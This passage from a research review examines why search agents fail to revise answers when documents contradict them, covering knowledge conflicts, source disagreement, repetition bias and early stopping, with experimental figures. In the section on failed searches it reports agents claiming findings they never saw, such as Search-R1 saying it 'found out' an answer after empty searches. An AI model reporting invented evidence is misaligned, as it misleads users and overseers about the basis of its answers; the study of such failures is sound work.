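| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% |

The first column is the cleanest test of the third explanation, because the model has its knowledge from training but has not stated an answer. Four of the five models followed the false sentence at least 96% of the time, so what they had learned in training rarely outweighed it.

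Resistance grew once the model's own answer was in the conversation. Jeripity Venkata interprets this as a sign that stating the answer makes the model draw on what it learned in training. But a bias towards a visible earlier answer, as in the second explanation, would produce the same drop. Also, only the last version said that a source disagreed, which may have alerted the model to a dispute. DeepSeek was less resistant than its 53.4% suggests, because it gave neither answer in about a quarter of cases and kept its own in only about 21%.

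All the sentences were meant to be false, so a model was right to resist them. Some were absurd, such as one naming an Assyrian king as the father of the US senator Rand Paul. The models' closed-book answers were also often wrong, with accuracy between 40% and 62%, so many of the choices were between two wrong answers. The experiment therefore measures how firmly models hold answers they learned in training, but not how often they would reject a true correction.

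### Well-known facts and changing facts

Better support for the third explanation comes from comparing famous subjects with obscure ones. Jeripity Venkata divided the questions into three equal groups by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. The following rates are for the version with the model's answer in an earlier turn:

| Model | Followed the false sentence, least-viewed subjects | Followed the false sentence, most-viewed subjects |
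|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 53.8% |

The wording and the presence of an earlier answer were the same for famous and obscure subjects, so neither can explain these differences. The models were apparently less likely to abandon facts they had seen more often in training. But when the conversation contained only the false sentence and no earlier answer, the subject's fame made little difference except for Llama.

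A model is more likely to be right about well-known facts, so holding on to them is usually sensible. When the prompt included Llama's closed-book answer, Llama followed the false sentence in 83% of cases where that answer was wrong and 57% of cases where it was right. The other four models showed no significant difference.

Not every model shows the popularity effect. Fouilhé and colleagues found a clear effect of how often a country's name appears in ordinary text in 17 of their 31 models, but none in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. They suggest that these models may have trained on so much text that they learned even rare facts firmly. Their measure of frequency may also be a poor match for Qwen's training data, which is not public.

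How often a fact changes may matter more than how famous it is. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes experiments in which documents persuaded models less easily about facts that change over time or depend on viewpoint than about facts that never change. This variability predicted models' resistance better than a fact's popularity did. That is a problem for search agents because people often search when a fact may have changed.

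Jeripity Venkata looked for this effect using the number of edits to each subject's entry in Wikidata, an open database of facts, and found none. But most facts in PopQA are stable, such as who directed a film, and the count included edits to any part of an entry, so the test could easily have missed the effect.

Augenstein also reports that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject documents. With real web documents about disputed claims, rejection was rarer.

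### Wrong answers from training after a real search

This explanation can account for a failure to revise only when the trained-in answer is wrong and the document is right. The search runs by Pagadala and colleagues come close to testing this, because each planted answer was a mistake the model itself had made when answering without documents. In the control runs, which left that answer out of the conversation, the agents gave it on only 2% or 3% of questions, so training alone rarely produced it.

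For hard questions about obscure subjects, this is fairly strong evidence against the third explanation. It applies less to facts that a model has learned thoroughly but wrongly, such as the name of an official who has since left office. Most closed-book answers on BrowseComp-Plus are probably weak guesses that a model could easily replace.

Zhang and Li's biology agents often failed to follow reversed data, perhaps partly because their knowledge was firmer, but in that case the data were false.

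### Telling the model which source to use

In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, a simple instruction can outweigh every other factor. On 100 of the questions, one prompt told the models to answer only from the document, and another told them to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. Under the first instruction, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time. Under the second, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Gemini 12%, Llama 51% and DeepSeek 71%.

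The instruction showed that Gemini could use its trained-in knowledge against a document, although it had previously followed almost every false sentence even when its own answer was in the conversation. How much a model relies on training therefore partly depends on how it interprets its task. An agent whose prompt asks for answers based on search results will probably rely more on documents, though these experiments involved no searching.

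The effect of popularity reappeared under the second instruction. Llama followed the false sentence for 56% of the least-viewed subjects and 27% of the most-viewed.

### Memory and context inside the model

Some researchers have looked inside the model for the competition between what it learned in training and what the documents say. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier words to the position where the model will write the next one. GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, has 1,200 attention heads.

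Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave models a prompt saying that the capital of France is Rome and then asked for the capital of France. They traced what happened by blocking parts of the model and measuring how the probability of each answer changed. In GPT-2 XL, the process had roughly three steps:

1. Early layers add detail to the representation of each word.
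2. Attention heads carry the content of the question to the final position.
3. In later layers, some heads bring in "Paris" from what the model learned in training, while others copy "Rome" from the prompt.

Jin and colleagues called the two groups in the last step *memory heads* and *context heads*. Across eight models, removing selected heads raised either the average rate of trained-in answers from 50% to 94% or the rate of answers from the prompt from 50% to 89%, depending on which heads they removed. This is causal evidence that the two answers compete inside these models, all of which are small and old by current standards.

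However, the same head can promote the trained-in answer with one document and the document's answer with another. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tested a small model, Gemma-2b, with a document consisting of one false sentence, and identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the document's answer. These heads seemed to promote the trained-in answer. When a fluent false paragraph replaced the sentence, removal of two of the four heads instead lowered the probability of the document's answer, by 17 and 13 percentage points, and raised that of the trained-in answer, by 9 and 7.

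Heads can switch roles because each one works on the output of earlier layers, which depends on the whole prompt. A different document changes a head's input, so the same operation may bring in a different answer.

For the same reason, the effects of changing several heads don't simply add up. With a fluent false paragraph in the prompt, the trained-in answer had a probability of 3%. Li and colleagues raised it to 12% by switching off the most helpful head and to 24% by switching off the top three, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 14%. An engineer could not make an agent rely more on documents just by finding its memory heads and turning them down.

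### Comparing answers with and without the document

A final answer shows which side won, but not how much the document counted. To find that out, researchers can compare the probabilities that a model gives to two answers before and after it reads the document. If A is the trained-in answer and B the document's answer, the document's effect on the odds is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{P(B \mid \text{question, document})\,/\,P(A \mid \text{question, document})}{P(B \mid \text{question})\,/\,P(A \mid \text{question})}$$

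Suppose a model without documents gives Aldmoor a probability of 80% and Kelsmere 2%, which is 40 to 1 in favour of Aldmoor. After it reads the county history, it gives Aldmoor 30% and Kelsmere 60%, or 2 to 1 in favour of Kelsmere. The document has changed the odds by a factor of 80. On another question, the model might start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the answer it learned in training. A document that changed the odds by the same factor would leave the odds at 12.5 to 1, and the model would keep its answer.

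The model gave both documents the same weight, but its initial confidence was much higher in its second answer, so it changed only the first. A count of final answers would make it look as if the model had accepted one document and ignored the other.

Testing a model without the document also shows whether it had any knowledge to override. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the correct author of any of the books without a document, so the small models that very readily accepted false claims about authorship may have had no correct answer to override. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) raises the same problem with the memorisation ratio, since a low ratio may mean only that the model never learned the original answer.

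In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, larger models favoured answers learned in training more than smaller models did, partly because they had learned more facts. But the question's wording could matter even more than size. Changing only the wording moved Qwen3-14B's rate of such answers by 95 percentage points. A rate measured with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in an agent, where the prompt is very different.

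### When the search finds nothing

Models can also answer from what they learned in training when a search doesn't find the answer. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested this in *Search Engines Never Say No*, using 557 questions and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They removed every passage that contained the answer, then compared an ordinary search tool, which would return irrelevant passages, with one that returned a message that it had found no reliable results. The experiment concerns missing rather than contradicting evidence, but it shows which models fall back on training when they have nothing else.

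For Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, the message raised the average rate of abstention from 24% to 84%. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 hardly reacted, going from 1.4% to 3.2%. With the message, these two gave the correct answer without any supporting passage on 39% of the questions, and a wrong or hedged one on about 43%. (The scoring matched text strictly, so the second figure may be too high.)

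An instruction in the system prompt to answer "unknown" without supporting evidence worked better on these two models, raising abstention to 17% with the ordinary search tool. But for Opus 5.5, it mostly removed correct answers. On the questions taken from real search queries, correct answers from memory fell from 42% to 22%, while wrong ones fell only from 53% to 51%. A user who needs a source for every claim might accept that loss.

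What the models learned in training also influenced their searches. Chandradevan and colleagues used a filter to remove any remaining passage that contained the correct answer. It removed at least one passage in 27% to 36% of the Claude models' searches, compared with 18% to 24% of the Qwen models'. The researchers attribute the difference to Claude often searching for a tentative answer from its training. When that answer is wrong, searching for it would lead an agent away from the evidence against it, so training can also cause the failures described under the first explanation.

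Some agents also present memory as if it were evidence. *SciLENS* (2026) describes an agent that failed to find the passage it needed in a set of abstracts, decided to rely on what it already knew, and gave a wrong answer. In Chandradevan and colleagues' tests, Search-R1, a small model trained to search, wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius" after four searches had returned nothing. In 72% of the runs where the tool refused and the model answered wrongly, the model's reasoning included reports of findings it had never seen. Such a sentence stays in the context, where nothing marks it as a guess. If a contradicting document turns up later, the agent may treat the conflict as a disagreement between two sources.

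## Fourth explanation: the agent cannot settle disagreements between sources

In most of the experiments so far, a document contradicted something the model had said or learned. On the web, another document often supports the contradicted answer. The fourth explanation is that the agent understands the contradicting page but has no reliable way to tell which source to believe. It therefore merges the two accounts, sides with the one that more pages support, or keeps the answer it had.

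Suppose the agent in the Tarrowby Bridge run had found a travel site that credited Edith Vale with the design before it opened the county history. Hiding its earlier answer or telling it to trust documents over memory would not help, because both claims come from documents. The agent would need to know who wrote each page, when, and from what sources. Shao and colleagues found that the strongest models combine reports almost perfectly once they know how reliable each one is, so the weak point is probably judging reliability. This explanation predicts that agents will do better when they know why their sources disagree, and that irrelevant features such as repetition will sway them when they don't know.

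### Five kinds of disagreement

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, argue that the right response depends on the cause of the disagreement. They collected 458 questions with about nine search results each, and expert annotators sorted them into five types:

| Type | Example question | What a good answer does | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? (One page gives 10 April 1912, another April 1912.) | States the answer plainly | 161 |
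| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? (It depends on the city.) | Combines the answers without presenting a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Describes the disagreement neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? (Pages give 35, 37 and 38.) | Gives the newest figure | 62 |
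| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? (One page gives the date of the last episode.) | Ignores the wrong page | 5 |

A response that suits one type of disagreement can be a mistake in another. One answer to the *Prison Break* question said that the season premiered on 4 April 2017 and was released on 30 May. It included both sources' dates, but only the April date is right.

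An agent needs to replace a contradicted answer when the source for that answer is outdated or false. But when sources give complementary information, they only appear to contradict each other. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the search previews gave 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that these dates belong to different events in the company's history, but an agent that judged only from the previews would see a conflict.

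The numbers in the table reflect how Cattan and colleagues chose their questions, so they don't show how common each type is on the web. Five cases of misinformation are also too few to measure how well models handle it.

### Recognising why sources disagree

The five models that Cattan and colleagues tested named the right type for 53% to 65% of the questions. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later reached 70% with Gemini 3.8 Flash on 406 of the same questions.

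Models also often respond in a way that doesn't suit the type of conflict. With an ordinary prompt, a judge model rated 59% to 68% of responses as suitable. When the prompt named the correct type, the figure rose by an average of 24 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst on conflicting opinions, where 36% of its responses were suitable, compared with 74% to 83% for the other types. It tended to present only one viewpoint or strongly favour one. When the prompt named the type, 88% of its responses to these questions were suitable.

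These gains seem to support the fourth explanation, but they concern the presentation of answers more than their correctness. On questions with a single right answer, 87% to 92% of the responses already included it, and naming the type made almost no difference. (Most of these questions involved no conflict, so the average could hide a lower rate on the others.)

The size of the gain also depends on the judge. When Khatri and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, their main judge approved 88% of the responses to an ordinary prompt, compared with 66% in the original study. Naming the correct type added 7 points with that judge and 6 with another. Using the model's own guess instead added 4 points with the main judge and none with the other. Their prompt also described the desired response for each type, so part of the gain may come from the model following those instructions.

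To get more cases of misinformation, Khatri and colleagues took 96 questions whose sources agreed and rewrote one search result for each to give a wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised misinformation in 52% of the cases and reported no conflict in 28%. A single dissenting page is evidently easy to overlook, and the county history, though correct, could be such a page.

GPT-5 makes more wrong choices when conflicts are harder to resolve. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that it answered correctly in 68% of conflicts about facts that change over time, 62% of those involving misinformation, and 44% of those where the sources' reasoning led to different conclusions. In a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden states differed depending on whether the documents conflicted, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean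 the model failed to detect the conflict.

### Conflicts that the agent acknowledges or misses

An agent's final answer may not reveal whether it noticed a conflict. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, therefore put each run through up to six checks and stop at the first one it fails:

1. The main claim cites a relevant document.
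2. At least two cited documents support the claim.
3. Those documents go back to at least two independent origins.
4. If the retrieved documents disagree, the answer acknowledges it.
5. The answer attributes each position to its source. If the documents agree, it claims neither more nor less than they support.
6. If there is a conflict, the answer weighs the authority, date and internal consistency of the sources.

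A run's score is the number of the check it fails, or 7 if it passes them all.

They applied the checks to 256 runs of Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All the runs had ended in answers that Tencent's own system marked correct. In 85 of them, the cited pages shared a single origin, and in another 32, the agent didn't mention a conflict. Those 32 are 12.5% of all the runs but 22% of the 144 that reached the fourth check. Some of the 144 contained no conflict, so the rate among runs that did must be higher still. The study shows that agents often leave contradictions unmentioned, but it doesn't show how often this leads to a wrong answer, because all the answers had been marked correct.

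Zhao and colleagues then trained a small model to carry out the checks, which it did with 84% accuracy. They used its scores to train Qwen3-8B to write better answers from fixed search results. On 512 questions, the average score given by a separate judge rose from 2.83 to 4.19. Most of the improvement was in citation. The number of answers without a valid citation or a second supporting source fell from 228 to 24. Among the answers that reached the fourth check, the share that missed a conflict fell only from 39% to 35%. The questions in this group were not the same before and after training, but the comparison suggests that acknowledging conflicts is harder to teach than citing sources.

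### What makes one source win

When an agent can't check a claim directly, it has to go by features of the sources. Models respond to several features that deserve little weight:

| Feature | Effect on models | Weight it deserves |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Repeated text can beat a more authoritative source | Only as much as each repetition adds independent checking |
| Position | Earlier documents tend to win | Little, unless the search engine ranks pages by reliability |
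| Fluency and detail | Models accept fluent, detailed falsehoods more readily | Little, because false pages can be fluent too |
| Date | Models classify conflicts about as well without publication dates | A lot for facts that change, little for fixed ones |
| Authority | Models prefer official sources but can easily lose the preference | A lot, if the source was in a position to know |

Khatri and colleagues removed every publication date and found no significant change in accuracy for any of the 12 models they tested. The models apparently recognised outdated pages from their content, including phrases such as "former" or "as of". That would not help with an old page without such clues.

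In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether models give more weight to a source's authority or to repetition. They showed 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or event. Most models favoured a government agency or a newspaper over a private individual or a social media user. But when the social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's. The result was similar whether one user supplied both copies or two users supplied one each. But when both users' names appeared above a single table, the models still preferred the government's, so they were responding to repeated text more than to the number of people behind it. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually did not remove it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and had to choose without reasoning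 first.

Rewording the copies does not solve the problem. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers to disputed yes-or-no questions. Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer on 63% of questions when the documents were distinct and on 70% when they were paraphrases of one document. The other three models also changed their answers more often with paraphrases, by 6 to 12 percentage points. However, the paraphrased sets may have been larger, because the collection averages fewer than five genuine documents per side of a question, while a model can produce any number of paraphrases.

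Repetition influenced the models less when they had already seen a document on each side. They changed their answers less often, and Llama gave more weight to distinct documents than to paraphrases, though smaller models did not always do so. An agent that has already seen the contradiction may therefore be less vulnerable to copies than one that has seen only one side.

A model's own account of which source most influenced its answer is unreliable. Naphade removed documents one at a time to find the most influential one, and Llama identified that document on only 26% of questions.

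### Text against database entries

Even the format of a source can decide which one wins. The ConflictQA benchmark, from Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, sets text passages against entries from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples such as "Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City". In each test, either the triples or the text contain a false answer, and the prompt warns that the evidence may conflict. The table shows how often five of the 12 models gave exactly the right answer to questions that either source could settle alone:

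| Model | No conflict | False triples, true text | True triples, false text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87% | 32% | 52% |
| o3-mini | 87% | 38% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86% | 30% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 33% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 8% | 52% |

All 12 models did worse when the triples (short database entries) were false than when the text was false, so they relied more on the triples. Asking for step-by-step reasoning shifted them towards the text. This made 11 of the 12 more accurate when the triples were false, but it made weaker models such as Qwen3-8B less accurate when the text was false.

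GPT-4o's answers about where Nixon died show both tendencies. The triple correctly gave New York City, while a false passage gave Los Angeles. GPT-4o named both cities when asked for a direct answer, but chose Los Angeles when asked to reason first, citing the text's detailed context.

Zhao and colleagues had models list every candidate answer with an explanation before choosing one. On these simple questions, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 33% to 43% when the triples were false, but lowered it from 47% to 42% when the text was false. The procedure makes a model consider both answers, but gives it no new information about which source is reliable.

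The scoring probably exaggerates the failure. An answer that names both cities counts as wrong, yet the evidence had no authors or dates that could show which source to trust. A model that didn't already know where Nixon died could only guess or report both.

### Three copied pages against one record

Suppose an agent finds three travel sites that credit Vale with Tarrowby Bridge, all copied from one old guidebook. It also finds the original building contract, which names Thomas Reeve. Travel sites are right 70% of the time on such matters and contracts 90% of the time. Only these two candidates are possible, and the agent begins with no preference between them. Under Bayes' rule, its conclusion depends on how it counts the pages:

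| How the agent treats the sources | Belief in Vale | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent pages, each right 70% of the time | 84% | Vale |
| Three independent travel sites and a contract that is right 90% of the time | 59% | Vale |
| Three travel sites that partly share their errors (a correlation of 0.3) and the contract | 31% | Reeve |
| One guidebook, copied three times, and the contract | 21% | Reeve |

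The agent has to recognise that the contract is the better source and also notice that the three sites are copies, for instance from identical sentences or a shared mistake. Rewording can hide these signs. Metales and colleagues used a text-matching program to find copied news articles. It caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 articles that language models had rewritten.

Metales and colleagues also tested whether models treat copies of a report as confirmation. They showed four models false claims about invented people, with no contradicting source. With one report, Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims and phi4 accepted 21%. With three identical reports from different outlets, they accepted 71% and 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% with one report and only 76% with three, a difference that could be due to chance, but it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded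 differently.

A note that the identical reports were all reprints of one wire story barely affected the two small models. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, although it had accepted 64% of them when given only one report. Three copies should count as one report, so Gemini in effect gave them too little weight.

An instruction to count each source only once works for exact copies, but it discards information when each report involved some separate checking. Shao and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction almost perfectly, but that it made their probability estimates worse when the errors in several reports from one source were independent.

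Some evidence suggests that current models can favour primary records. In Xiao and Yu's test, first-hand records supported the correct answer and later records supported the user's wrong guess. Claude Opus 5 resisted the guess. But both sides had the same number of documents, so the test doesn't show whether Opus 5 would side with a single contract against several copies.

### When the right answer is to report the disagreement

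One objection is that many conflicts have no single right answer. Experts may be divided, or the available sources may be equally good, and an agent that declines to choose is then behaving correctly. Three of the six types of conflict that Yang and colleagues define call for a balanced summary: differences of viewpoint, differences in level of detail, and names shared by several people or things.

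The objection is sound for such cases, but models often choose between sources without a good reason. Schuster and colleagues used tables about invented subjects, so a model could not determine which table was right. Yet when the models could answer that the question was impossible to settle, nine of the 13 gave that answer an average probability below 13%.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, offer a way to measure whether a response acknowledges disagreement. A model first splits the response into separate claims. It then labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim is conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The method produces two scores, and lower is better for both. One is the share of claims that are conflicted, so a response with four conflicted claims out of six scores 0.67. The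 other is the average, over all claims, of

$$\frac{\text{contradicting documents}}{\text{supporting documents} + \text{contradicting documents}}$$

A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it, which rewards wording that covers both sides. In the bridge example, the possible responses would score as follows, if the program treats each as one claim:

| Response | Supporting | Contradicting | Average ratio |
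|---|---|---|---|
| Vale designed the bridge | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Reeve designed the bridge | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Travel sites credit Vale, but the building contract names Reeve | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The response that reports the disagreement gets the best score, as intended. But the ratio also ranks the wrong definite answer above the right one, because it counts copies separately and gives every source equal weight. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is a problem. They also warn that the method can penalise a careful response if the program splits it into separate claims, such as "travel sites credit Vale" and "the contract names Reeve".

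This may partly explain why prompting for balance had so little effect in their tests. They had three models write reports from conflicting documents, and about half of the claims were conflicted. Instructions to hedge and acknowledge conflicts changed that share by less than 2 percentage points in either direction.

Pointing out specific conflicts worked better. Liu and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, then told them which conflicts the method had found and asked again. On the questions with conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed five of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. But a model that knows about a conflict does not necessarily know which source to believe. One model first answered, correctly, that importing and selling gum are illegal in Singapore but chewing it is not. After the feedback,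 it switched to the wrong answer because several documents stated that chewing it was illegal too.

An agent can also report a disagreement when the evidence supports choosing one answer. Cattan and colleagues found that models often hedged when the sources agreed or when a newer page had replaced an older one. In the bridge example, the agent is 79% sure of Reeve after reading the contract, so it should name Reeve and mention the travel sites' claim. If its belief were near 50% and it could find no more evidence, it should give both names.

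In a multi-hop question, the agent also has to carry the disagreement through to the final answer. The user asked for the designer's home town, so an agent that can't decide between Vale and Reeve has to look up both home towns and answer that the town is Aldmoor if Vale designed the bridge and Kelsmere if Reeve did. If it notes the dispute but researches only Vale, it will still answer Aldmoor.

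## Fifth explanation: the agent answers before it has checked

An agent can weigh two sources against each other only if it keeps searching after it finds the first. According to the fifth explanation, many agents answer once they reach a plausible conclusion, without running any check that could overturn it, because neither their design nor their training requires one. In the Tarrowby Bridge run, the agent could have answered "Aldmoor" at step 3, when it had an accurate biography of Edith Vale but no evidence that she designed the bridge.

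This explanation overlaps with the first, since an agent that stops early also misses the pages it would have found later. But it implies a different fix. If agents stop too soon, making them check before they answer should raise accuracy with the same model and search engine. Xiao and Yu's experiment with wrong guesses gives some support for this, because telling GPT-5.6 Sol to search for contrary evidence nearly eliminated its losses.

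### Answering without opening a page

The most basic check is to open a passage. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (Roh and Han, 2026) studies agents that often skip this step. The agents had one tool that searched and returned short extracts from five passages, and another that opened a passage in full. Their instructions were to open at least one passage before answering, unless an extract already contained the exact answer.

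GPT-5 mini, on its lowest reasoning setting, often answered without opening any passages. To trace the source of such answers when they were wrong, Roh and Han pooled them across several models and settings and searched the unopened passages for the name in each answer. The name appeared in the first 300 characters of a passage in 24% of cases, and somewhere in the full text in 60%. The agents saw extracts chosen to match their queries, so the share of cases in which they could have seen the name is probably between 24% and 60%. In the rest, they must have relied on memory or guessed.

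Roh and Han then added a rule called READ-GATE to the program around the model. If the agent tries to answer before it has opened a passage, the program rejects the answer and tells it to open a promising one first. The model, the search engine and the reasoning setting stay the same. The table shows the results on 1,000 questions from each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Answered without opening anything, no rule | Accuracy, no rule | Accuracy, READ-GATE | Gain on questions where the agent had opened nothing |
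|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 22% | 79.6% | 82.8% | 14.9 points |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 26% | 64.4% | 69.7% | 19.9 points |
| MuSiQue | 66% | 34.2% | 43.6% | 14.9 points |

The gains in the last column account for almost all of the overall improvement. On HotpotQA, for example, a 14.9-point gain on 215 of the 1,000 questions adds 3.2 points to the total.

A stricter prompt, which told the agent never to rely on extracts, worked less well. The agent still opened no documents on 12%, 21% and 48% of the questions, and accuracy changed by 0.0, −2.8 and +3.2 points.

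Roh and Han also tried inserting the top passage into the conversation as a user message, instead of making the agent open it. This changed accuracy by −0.1, −7.4 and +3.9 points. They suggest that the agent benefits from choosing to read, but the format of the message explains part of the difference. On 53 HotpotQA questions, READ-GATE succeeded and the inserted passage failed. In 21 of those, the model replied to the message as if chatting, for instance by offering to reconsider. In a smaller test on MuSiQue, a passage formatted as a tool result raised accuracy by 5.2 points, compared with 8.2 for READ-GATE. The passage's text therefore seems to provide more than half of the benefit.

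READ-GATE did not help when GPT-5 mini could reason for longer. On the medium setting, it did not change accuracy on HotpotQA, but lowered it by 7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4 points on MuSiQue, with 100 questions each. The agent already opened pages more reliably on this setting, so the rule had less to correct. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the rule raised the share of runs that reached the ten-step limit from 15% to 35%. The agent lost eight correct answers there, all in runs that reached the limit and ended in an abstention or a partial answer.

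However, more reasoning doesn't always lead an agent to read more. When Roh and Han switched on extended thinking in Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of runs that opened nothing rose by 6 percentage points on HotpotQA, 25 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 43 on MuSiQue. The number of correct answers out of 1,000 fell by 44, 67 and 73 respectively, although cut-off responses caused some of the drop on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

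None of these agents started with a planted wrong answer, so the experiment shows the harm of skipping evidence but doesn't test revision directly. READ-GATE is also easy to satisfy, because any opened passage counts. The Tarrowby agent had opened Vale's biography by step 3, so the rule would have let it answer "Aldmoor".

### Checking every part of the question

A stricter design makes the agent account for each fact it needs. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. An agent might settle on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, instead of Frederick Douglass, who published it, and spend the rest of its searches on Nell's marriage.

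Their system, ExecutionRAG, keeps a list of the sub-questions that still need answers. It works in four steps:

1. The agent runs one search and uses the results to write the list.
2. It picks an open item and searches for it.
3. It marks the item as resolved when it judges the evidence sufficient, and records the supporting passages.
4. It answers when no items remain open, or gives a partial answer if its budget runs out.

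The program prevents open items from disappearing without a reason, but the model decides when an item is resolved. Wei and colleagues compared this system with a similar agent that had no list, using GPT-4o-mini and 1,000 MuSiQue questions. They repeated the test with two embedding models, the part of the search engine that matches queries to passages. The table shows the number of wrong answers of each kind, with approximate figures worked out from rounded percentages:

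| Recorded cause | MiniLM, no list | MiniLM, list | Qwen3, no list | Qwen3, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | 382 | 234 | 383 | 274 |
| Reasoning error, including items resolved too early | about 50 | about 139 | about 46 | about 120 |
| Abstention | about 39 | about 69 | about 69 | about 97 |
| All wrong answers, including scoring errors | 551 | 533 | 577 | 572 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the list helps the agent find evidence, and that the main remaining problem is checking whether the evidence is sufficient. But the large drop in errors from missing evidence is less certain than it looks, because they classified errors differently depending on whether the agent had a list. If an agent with a list marked an item as resolved while a necessary passage was missing, they counted a reasoning error. An agent without a list has no items to mark, so they counted the same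 failure as missing evidence. With MiniLM, agents with a list could therefore have given anywhere from 234 to about 373 wrong answers while lacking a necessary passage, compared with 382 for agents without one.

The total number of wrong answers does not depend on these categories, and it fell by only 18 and 5. (The paper also reports 50.2% accuracy for the MiniLM version with the list, which would mean 498 wrong answers rather than 533.) The list helped more on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 74.3% with MiniLM.

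A list would have made the Tarrowby agent ask who designed the bridge. But if Vale's biography mentioned work on the bridge, the agent might have marked the question as resolved and continued to Aldmoor.

### Models that stop early

Some models stop sooner than others. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models on 1,011 multiple-choice questions about computer science papers. The agent starts from one paper, follows citations to others, and has a limited budget for searching and reading. For 443 of the questions, it needs evidence from two papers.

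Park and colleagues describe the GPT models as committing early, while the Claude models and GLM-5.1 verify first. They base this partly on what each model did after reading the second necessary paper. They also counted how often a model stopped after reading only one, without any further reading or navigation. The table gives both measures for the two-paper questions, with accuracy on the whole benchmark in the last column:

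| Model | Answered immediately after both papers | Wrote a note before answering | Stopped after one paper, as a share of runs that missed a paper | Stopped after one paper, as a share of all two-paper questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 66% | 1% | 35% | 13% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39% | 30% | 53% | 19% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | 65% | 37% | 8% | 77.5% |
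| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 64% | 25% | 10% | 76.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4% | 40% | 33% | 11% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 10% | 17% | 4% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 4% | 4% | 2% | 54.7% |

(The main text of the paper gives the GPT models' share of premature stops as 34% to 44%, but its detailed results give 35% and 53%.)

The model families differ less than their labels imply. Among runs that missed a paper, Opus 4.6 stopped after the first one slightly more often than GPT-5.3 Codex. The GPT models stopped early on a larger share of all two-paper questions, but they also answered more questions correctly than the Claude models and GLM-5.1.

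The notes are also a poor measure of how much the agent checks. The agent writes them with a private reasoning tool that brings in no new evidence. The GPT models ran with built-in reasoning switched on, so they could have compared the options without using that tool.

Agents sometimes answered correctly after stopping at one paper. GPT-5.3 Codex's scores imply that it got about three quarters of the two-paper questions right when it hadn't read both papers. Without any tools, it answered 49% of the full benchmark correctly, so it could often combine prior knowledge with one paper, or rule out the other options. Gemini 3 Flash seldom stopped after one paper but did much worse, partly because 28% of its runs exceeded the token limit.

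### Wrong answers with and without enough evidence

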